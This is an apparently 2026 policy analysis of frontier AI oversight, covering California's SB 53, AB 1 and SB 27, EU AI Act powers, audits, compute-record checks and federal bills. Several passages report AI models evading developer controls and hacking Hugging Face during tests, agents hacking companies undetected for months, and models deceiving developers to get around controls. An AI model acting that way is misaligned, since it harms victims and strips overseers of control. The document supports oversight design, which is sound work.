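SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. The report called its ethos "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, explains that under this approach companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check the companies' claims.

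Before training, a framework shows which dangers the developer intends to test for and what it promises to do if it finds them. At release, the developer must publish its risk assessment results and say whether outside evaluators took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Between those points, the public learns very little. The developer sends summaries of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, but it may specify another "reasonable schedule" instead, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes.

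The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and McGuireWoods (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. Bad publicity probably deters a company of that size more than the fine does.

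Even an honest report contains choices that a reader can easily mistake for technical facts. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) takes an example from OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to do it. The company cautiously assumed that Astra was able and counted the refusal as a success. A less cautious developer could count refusals as failures, which would make the model look much safer on the same test.

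Martino Lena wants the European regulator to publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers make such judgments, so that each developer has to say what it chose and why. This would make reports easier to compare, but it wouldn't reveal a test that a developer ran but left out of its report.

### Incident reports

What counts as an incident matters more than how quickly a developer must report it. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours.

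California's definition covers four kinds of event. Two count only if someone is injured or killed, either because a person stole or tampered with a model's parameters or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

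The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify because OpenAI's models had evaded the company's controls, but nobody was hurt and OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities at the time. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year had to be reported. Companies volunteered much of what the public knows about models escaping control.

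A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". If an agent goes unnoticed for 90 days and the developer has the usual 15 days to report it, the state may hear about it 105 days after it began. California's proposed AB 1 would shorten the usual deadline to 24 hours and the urgent one to one hour, but with a 24-hour deadline the state could still wait 91 days. Finding the agent sooner would save far more time than reporting it faster, and how soon it is found depends on how well someone monitors the model.

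The public can't yet judge from official figures how well developers have complied. The incident reports are exempt from public-records law, and the state's first annual summary, due in 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated. Just before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies in a Stanford group's study regularly produced incident reports, and that the companies' average transparency score had fallen over the year. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

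According to Counsel Stack, the law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. But the Office of Emergency Services may also review reports from members of the public, so a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into can tell the state directly. A victim's report is useful because the developer has no control over it.

### Employees who speak up

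At any stage from planning to release, an employee can reveal what a developer left out of its reports. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

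Whistleblower protection is the only tool in the table that works without the company's cooperation, an inspector or data from compute providers. But a regulator can't predict when someone will come forward, and someone who works on one part of a model may not see the danger in the whole. The protection also covers too few people. An engineer who schedules jobs in a data centre may be the first to notice an undeclared training run, yet have no formal responsibility for safety. If the engineer works for the compute provider, only general employment law applies, not SB 53's special protections. AB 1 would strengthen the protections.

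A whistleblower is most valuable to a regulator that can follow up. The regulator can work out which records to demand from one detail, such as the name of a test that the company stopped halfway.

### Demands for documents

The European Union has the clearest power to demand records. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), and require corrective measures, including withdrawal of the model from the European market (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

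A request under Article 91 must state its purpose and specify the information required. This protects companies from open-ended searches, but it also means the AI Office needs to know roughly what exists before it can ask. For example, it can demand the results of a test mentioned in a developer's published report, but it is much less likely to ask about an internal model it has never heard of.

Developers also shape the documents that the AI Office receives. Most developers show compliance through a voluntary code of practice. Martino Lena says the code identifies the stages where disclosure is due but lets the developer decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Two companies could answer the same request fully and honestly with files that can't be compared. Fines for incorrect or misleading answers discourage lying, but they do little when a developer never created a record.

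### Outside audits

An auditor compares what a company wrote with what it did. Auditing has been spreading quickly as an idea. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The Massachusetts Senate passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill lacks that provision, which will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

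California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. SB 813, which LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records as law since 9 September 2026, creates state-approved "independent verification organizations", whose use is voluntary. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, says that an audit would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability in a later lawsuit. A companion law, AB 1405, sets independence and reporting standards for AI auditors and requires them to join a state register from 2029. Newsom's September order told the responsible agency to publish its criteria for the verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and to start work on the register by 1 December 2027.

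The federal government has preferred a voluntary White House accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published for it on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and then give it nothing to examine until the summer.

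Under such arrangements, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Johnson reported in October that lawmakers who want mandatory AI audits are still learning about the pitfalls (Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). One of the better-understood pitfalls is payment by the client. In a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

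The conflict could be worse in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can offend one without losing much revenue. If a specialist AI auditor earns equal income from five developers, losing one costs it a fifth of its revenue, and the other four will learn why. Spreading compute doesn't change this, because the number of developers stays small.

Even an independent auditor can miss a problem if the developer selects the records. Suppose that 5% of the logs of a developer's internal agents contain a serious breach of its rules. If the auditor draws 60 logs at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is:

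1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the developer chooses the 60 logs, it can make the chance zero. An audit contract should therefore say who draws the sample and give the auditor a complete list to draw from, though the list's completeness is harder to guarantee.

### Government tests

A government laboratory has no commercial reason to please a developer, and it can use classified knowledge of weapons or hacking that a private auditor lacks. However, it has difficulty getting access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models before release by agreement with developers, but Anthropic did not give it early access to Mythos 5.1, as Martino Lena notes. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Both decisions may have had good reasons, but they show how much the timing and extent of voluntary access depend on one company.

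Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to evaluate a model when documents are insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through an API or to the source code. The developer still knows the model far better than the testers do, including which prompts and tools bring out its best performance. Testers can therefore confirm an ability when the model scores well, but they can't rule one out from a poor score, because they may not have found the right method.

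Testers must also know that they have the same model the developer uses. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's parameters that changes if any parameter changes. If the developer registers the hash of each important version, testers can confirm that their copy matches. An inspector could later check that the model on the developer's own servers has the same hash. But the hash covers only the parameters, so testers also need to know which tools the developer gives the model, how long it lets the model reason and how many copies work together.

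A single test also goes out of date quickly. If a developer updates its internal model every two weeks and a thorough evaluation takes six weeks, three newer versions exist by the time the results arrive. For models used internally, this is the strongest argument for having somebody at the developer permanently.

### Embedded evaluators under AB 1

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. The bill would put embedded evaluators into every large frontier developer, defined as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, actual enforcement and a lower compute threshold. The bill would also make developers assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it, so the evaluator would have a written assessment to check while the model was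 still inside the company.

The state would assign the evaluators, a large change from Anthropic's voluntary commitment, under which the company can presumably choose its examiners and end the arrangement. This would also avoid the arrangement that did the damage in Gujarat, where the factory picked its own auditor. Newsom's September order had asked for advice on placing state-approved verification organisations in developers' offices for "periodic audits". The advice, published on 18 November, went further and recommended independent testing and verification through training, development and deployment, according to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

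How much an evaluator can contribute depends on their access. For example, OpenAI decided in August 2026 to restrict Astra to more secure systems. An evaluator with only a desk and a weekly meeting would have learned what managers chose to mention. An evaluator could have judged whether the company reacted soon enough if they were able to read test results as they arrived, choose which logs to examine, question researchers and run further tests. However, each account with such broad permissions gives thieves another way to steal the model. It would be reasonable to require evaluators to work on the company's own secured machines and to prevent them from copying parameters.

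Evaluators assigned by the state may not stay independent. After years of working beside a team, they may start to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. The field is small, and people already move between organizations. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. None of these moves is improper, and experience inside a developer can make someone a better examiner. Rotating evaluators between companies and making them wait before joining one they examined would reduce the risk, but both measures would make recruitment harder.

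Recruitment may be the main constraint. If six developers each needed a team of eight, the state would need 48 people who can read training code and recognise a dangerous result. It would have to compete for them with companies that pay leading researchers enormous sums. The state could charge developers a fee, pay competitive salaries from a central fund and assign the staff itself. The Gujarat experiment suggests that who pays the auditor directly matters more than where the money originally comes from.

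Confidentiality is a harder problem because developers have secrets to protect and the public has a real interest in the findings. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, it was deciding what the public could read about Anthropic. Instead, the evaluator could give the state its full report, and an official could decide what to remove from the public version after hearing the company's objections. Officials might remove too much, but the state would still have seen the full report. Developers would need strong assurance that an evaluator who later moved to another company could not take their methods there.

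The bill is not yet in force. California's attorney general co-sponsors it, and Mowshowitz lists several OpenAI employees among its supporters. Mowshowitz also expects the usual complaint that such rules entrench the largest companies. That complaint is weaker here than for most regulation, because the evaluators would go only to companies with large budgets. Moses explains that California bills ordinarily take effect in the January after they pass, and that an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, is one way to avoid the delay. On the ordinary timetable, evaluators would not arrive before January 2028. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, could stop them altogether. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

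California is considering putting overseers inside frontier laboratories. Hungary has proposed doing the same with EU safety teams, which would let the AI Office see models that haven't reached the European market.

### What happened at banks and nuclear plants

American regulators have kept examiners inside the largest banks, and inspectors at nuclear plants, for decades. Their failures are well documented.

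About 65 examiners from one federal regulator were working on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its London traders lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate subcommittee found the next year that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the regulator. The examiners had also failed to follow up when the reports they did receive showed the traders breaking their risk limits. Working on site didn't help the examiners much, because they still relied on reports the bank had prepared.

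At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a lining about a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's pressurised water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant, and inspectors had known of acid deposits on the lid but had not understood how serious they were. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that the commission's inspections and assessments had produced inaccurate and incomplete information on the plant's condition. The operating company later admitted that it had knowingly made false statements to the commission.

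Supervisors can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not acted forcefully enough on those they identified.

These cases are more useful for designing resident supervision than for judging whether it works, because nobody investigates the accidents that inspectors prevented. An evaluator needs the raw records as well as the company's summaries, enough expertise to recognise an unfamiliar danger, and someone with legal power who will act on a warning. The expertise is harder to find for AI. Long before Davis-Besse, engineers knew that boric acid corrodes steel, and specialists could have explained the deposits to an inspector who asked. Nobody has comparable experience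 with a model that may be able to design its successor. A reactor also changes little from year to year, whereas an evaluator at a frontier developer might face a new system every few weeks.

### Checking the account against compute records

Evaluators can examine only the work they know about. An outside record of compute helps show whether the developer has left anything out.

Suppose a developer rents 136,000 H100s and keeps them running for a whole quarter. Its providers bill it for 300 million chip-hours. The developer's own list of jobs, which the evaluator uses to choose what to inspect, adds up to 240 million. At half the chips' peak speed, the missing 60 million hours come to:

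60 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × (0.5 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is enough for a training run above the threshold in the state laws. The evaluator now knows to ask for an explanation, which may be innocent, such as idle machines or poor records.

The check gets harder when the compute is spread across several providers. If the same developer divides its work equally among twelve providers and leaves one off the list it gives the evaluator, the missing provider could supply about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the quarter, more than four times the European threshold. The other eleven bills would still match the developer's records. An evaluator could look for payments to the twelfth provider in the developer's accounts, but there would be none if a related company paid or an investor supplied the compute free. For developers that own their chips, the nearest substitutes for these bills are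 purchase records and electricity bills, which are less precise.

The other tools need providers' compute records to different degrees. A safety framework describes intentions, so compute records have no bearing on most of it. Incident reports benefit a little, since a provider may notice an agent renting machines without permission. A government test gives a valid result for the model tested regardless of compute records, but it can't reveal a model that the developer never submitted. Audits and demands for documents need provider data to establish whether a developer's records are complete. A second California bill, SB 27, would require independently verified monthly reports on how developers divide their compute, and checking that those reports are complete would also require provider data.

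In the example, the 60 million unexplained chip-hours might have gone to a dangerous new model, a failed experiment or tests of a safety measure. To find out, the evaluator has to read the logs and talk to the people who ran the jobs.

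## What could slow or stop a developer without control of its chips?

An evaluator inside a developer may find that a model is dangerous, but somebody else needs the legal power to act on the finding. A government that can't switch off the chips can still forbid a company to release a model, to use it or to keep improving it, and the order binds the company wherever its chips are. Legal brakes of this kind act at different moments:

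| Brake | When it acts | What it stops | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | When a model is ready for customers | Sale or publication | MONITOR Act |
| Approval before internal use | Before staff or agents start working with a model | The company's own use | SAFE AI Act draft |
| Emergency order | Once a serious danger appears | Whatever the order names | SAFE AI Act draft |
| Limit on pace | Throughout research | Research beyond a set amount or speed | California's SB 27 |
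| Liability | After harm, though fear of it may work earlier | Nothing directly | SAFE AI Act draft |
| Injunction | When a plaintiff persuades a judge | Whatever the judge forbids | A lawsuit of November 2026 |

When a restriction applies can matter as much as how strong it is. A ban on release does not limit internal use. SB 27, by contrast, would let customers use a new model immediately but make the developer's own researchers wait.

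### What Washington can require now

Executive Order 14409, which the White House published in June 2026, is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass its secret threshold and so become "covered frontier models".
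3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure firms, receive them.

The benchmark measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, do the assessments. It also wants public criteria for choosing trusted partners, because none exist.

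The Trump administration may be stricter in practice than the order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that a licensing law would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A request could be voluntary on paper and still work like a licensing rule if developers fear the consequences of refusing. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed what could follow a refusal on another matter. But such pressure works best on companies that want government business, and a developer can't easily challenge an unwritten rule in court.

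Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups called voluntary commitments inadequate in a September letter to the Senate. They asked for government standards and for independent examination of models before both internal and external use.

### Four federal proposals

By early December, members of Congress had published three substantial proposals to replace this arrangement. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had circulated its own draft in October.

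| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the developer | Independent verification organisations | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| Condition for release | A government licence | Government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards | No licence |
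| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for an imminent risk of great harm |
| Limits on pace | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Some would lapse |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three congressional proposals, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and maintain a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. In her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Sara Jacobs says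 the act includes civil penalties and is "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure. Under the July version, according to Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a developer would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks no later than the model's release. Large developers would also have to tell the Commerce Department about catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation in total. A violation lasting 100 days could therefore bring fines of up to $100 million under the FRONTIER Act, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

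Anthropic's draft bill sets the highest bar for intervention. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government would have to prove this to a court. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic defended the policies as sensible but said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

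These proposals differ most when the danger is uncertain. Suppose examiners think there is a 20% chance that a model could enable a billion-dollar cyberattack. A licensing agency could refuse the licence until it had better evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the release would go ahead, because a 20% chance would probably not persuade a court that the danger was imminent. If the examiners' estimates are accurate, one in five such models is dangerous. Anthropic's rule would allow its release, while the agency would hold back the four safe models as well. Delaying a safe model by months usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous one, but the balance changes if the agency takes years to decide or refuses licences for political reasons.

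In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. A licence for release would not yet have mattered. Anthropic's draft covers a model's use as well as its release, but early evidence about a restricted model would hardly have met its standard. Only the SAFE AI Act would have put government evaluators on site, with standards to apply, before OpenAI used the model internally.

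### Capacity to say yes or no

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for approval before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If six developers each finish an important new version every month, CAISI would have 72 versions to review each year. If a thorough review takes a team six weeks, one team can complete fewer than nine a year, so CAISI would need at least nine teams. With three, it could review about a third of the versions and would have to delay the rest or approve them without review.

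Approval before internal use would be harder to staff, because developers change their internal models more often than their public ones. An agency could review only changes above a certain size, but someone would have to measure the changes. The institute suggests that, with about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. That favours the SAFE AI Act's design, provided Congress pays for the staff.

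The timetable is a bigger weakness. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it becomes law. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will grow about sixfold in that time. Congress has not yet passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still unfinished when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

Emergency orders could fill some of the gap, and the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue them almost immediately. But an official has little time to check the evidence in an emergency, and may stop the wrong model or act on a grudge. A sensible design would make each order expire within a couple of weeks unless a judge extended it, which would limit the harm from an error while still allowing fast action.

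An order is also useless if the developer can't carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Ted Lieu's office announced the bill in July in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California legislators have also proposed emergency shutdown plans.

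### California's SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues examine it in the most detail in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They want the bill to pass and have advised one of its sponsors, but are frank about its faults.

The bill applies to any "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development, including compute and staff pay, in the past 12 months. From 1 April 2027, the bill would place two limits on these companies.

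One is a research compute cap, which limits the share of the company's compute that may go to frontier research, including training runs, experiments and AI agents that do research. The other is a delay before a new model may work on AI research. For a set period after a developer last changes the parameters of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, it may train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers and run it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank.

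Developers would also publish monthly reports disclosing the compute they use for risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The reports would also describe what the models can do and include surveys asking staff how much AI speeds up their work. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could set further limits, or a minimum share of compute for safety, after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options. The office would adjust the caps quarterly, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

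An April start is ambitious. California's legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), so meeting the April date would require an urgency clause.

### An example with four providers

Suppose a developer rents compute equal to a million H100s, split equally among four providers, and legislators set the research cap at 40%. "Other work" in the table includes serving customers and safety research.

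| Provider's location | Research | Other work | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 250,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Ohio | 150,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| Norway | 0 | 250,000 | 0% |
| Japan | 0 | 250,000 | 0% |
| Total | 400,000 | 600,000 | 40% |

The developer complies, even though the Texas provider supplies only research compute. The developer could move all its research to Norway and Japan and the total would be the same. The cap applies to the developer's accounts, so spreading the chips doesn't weaken the rule itself, but it does make the accounts harder to check. If the developer left out a fifth provider with 200,000 chips, all of them doing research, the true share would be 50% while the monthly report still showed 40%.

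A cap on a share also doesn't fix an amount. If R is research compute, S is all other compute and p is the cap, the developer must keep:

R ≤ S × p ÷ (1 − p)

If research is capped at 40% of chips, it can use up to two thirds as many chips as all other work. If other work doubles to 1.2 million chips because customers use the models more, research can double too, to 800,000. To hold research at 400,000 chips, the state would have to lower the cap to 25%. Whether the cap slowed research for long would therefore depend on the quarterly adjustments.

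Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that the bill could gain a year or so. The cap would have to be severe to do that by itself. If a developer had been using 60% of its compute for research and its total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a 40% cap would cut its research compute by a third, but growth would restore the old amount in about four months. A one-year setback would require a cap of about 18%. These figures concern compute, and ideas may advance at a different rate, but a high cap would gain very little time.

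The delay works differently, and it may slow a developer more as AI does more of the research. While people do most of the work, having to use a six-month-old model is a nuisance. But if each model designs the next one, a six-month delay allows at most two generations a year, however many chips the developer has. Amodei (2026) calls such a delay a "waiting period" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

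### Ways around the limits

Lifland and colleagues worry most about models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which escape the delay and may escape the cap. They think a new model of that size can probably already beat the older, larger models that would remain available under a delay of several months. That seems too strong if the smaller model benefits only from better training methods. GPT-6 Astra used about 94 times as much compute as the limit, and closing such a gap would take over four years if efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. A small model could catch up sooner by learning from a large model's answers or by reasoning for longer. The exemption is risky enough to remove, though the bill would still have some effect if the exemption stayed.

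The measure of compute is another weak point, because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Imagine a developer with equal numbers of chips for research and for customers. If it counts research in 16-bit operations and customer service in 8-bit ones, at peak speed, its reported research share is:

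1 ÷ (1 + 2) ≈ 33%

Counting chip-hours would give 50%. The state could close this loophole by requiring everyone to use the same method, such as counting in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does.

A developer could also let others do the research. Start-ups below the trigger could use the developer's newest model for AI research straight away, and the developer could get their discoveries through publication, a contract or a takeover. The law could count research that a developer commissions, but it would be hard to count published work by others that it reads.

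The monthly reports would not need independent verification until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no auditing power of its own before then. One of the paper's contributors puts the median date for an AI system that surpasses human AI researchers at May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. If they are even roughly right, the checks would start too late. The attorney general could seek a court order or fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or a still unspecified percentage of global revenue if that is higher. A percentage could deter even the richest developer, but only if someone can discover the violation.

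Another bill, SB 11, would temporarily ban self-improving AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what the ban would cover. It might include a coding agent that tidies up a training program, or only one that runs experiments and picks the best results. SB 27 partly avoids this problem because its cap counts every chip-hour of frontier research, whether a person or an agent does the work. However, its delay still depends on which improvements count as "material".

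### Limits on capability and the trouble with perplexity

Regulators could instead limit what models are able to do. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards that keep people in control, as Hashim and colleagues also note. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes the plan, in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Anyone who wanted to pass a limit would first have to show adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

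OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It follows directly from the loss L, the model's average error in predicting each token:

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among six equally likely tokens. The measure is attractive to a regulator because calculating it takes little compute, the result doesn't depend on a test designer's skill, and a developer can track it throughout a training run.

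But a limit would have to depend on very small differences in perplexity. By the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a perplexity of about 6.05, and one trained with ten times as much compute has about 5.87, which is 3% lower. Perplexity also depends on which text the developer tests and how it splits that text into tokens, and either choice could easily change the result by more than 3%.

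Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers can easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. These objections are convincing. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer could stay under the limit and keep gaining the abilities that worry people. A developer could also make its model look worse on the test text without reducing its useful abilities.

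Tests on long tasks would be closer to what matters, although developers can hold back on those too. According to Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. A regulator would need that kind of information before it could set a sensible capability limit. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

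Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also violate antitrust law. A July bill described by Schiff's office (2026) would protect agreements to delay or limit high-risk models if their only purpose was to reduce security risks and the companies gave written notice beforehand. Notice would help regulators tell a safety agreement from an ordinary cartel.

### Liability and court orders

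Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying may make it careful beforehand. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a September draft by Senate negotiators included a duty of care but would also have overridden state laws. Liability applies whether or not a model has been released. Hugging Face could make a claim under such a rule even though OpenAI's models were still in testing when they broke into its systems.

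Liability works less well for the largest harms. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It therefore has reason to spend only a tenth of what the danger would justify on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but Lorica doubts that insurers can price a risk with so little history. Courts would also have to separate faults in a model from mistakes by the company that deployed it. Those problems look manageable for ordinary accidents, and the Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm as the backstop that would create consequences for a developer that neglected its other duties.

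An injunction can stop a developer before any harm occurs. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

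If the plaintiffs won, a judge could punish disobedience as contempt of court, but winning will be difficult. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the state's main law of this kind have had to show that they lost money or property. That requirement suits a case about a misleading advertisement better than one about a future catastrophe. A judge would also have to define "the most advanced models" and supervise the halt without an agency's technical staff. The warnings are striking evidence that the danger is serious, but they don't identify a practice for a court to forbid. The lawsuit seems more likely to bring out internal documents or encourage legislators than to stop development.

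### Who would bear the cost

Critics often say that strict rules protect the largest companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills restrict only frontier developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be at a disadvantage. That is true compared with small companies, which fall below the $1 billion trigger, but less true compared with a well-funded newcomer. A percentage cap limits research relative to a developer's total work, and a developer with no customers does almost nothing but research. A start-up that spent $1.5 billion on research before its first sale could exceed any plausible cap from its first day, while an established rival with a huge customer base could lawfully run far more experiments.

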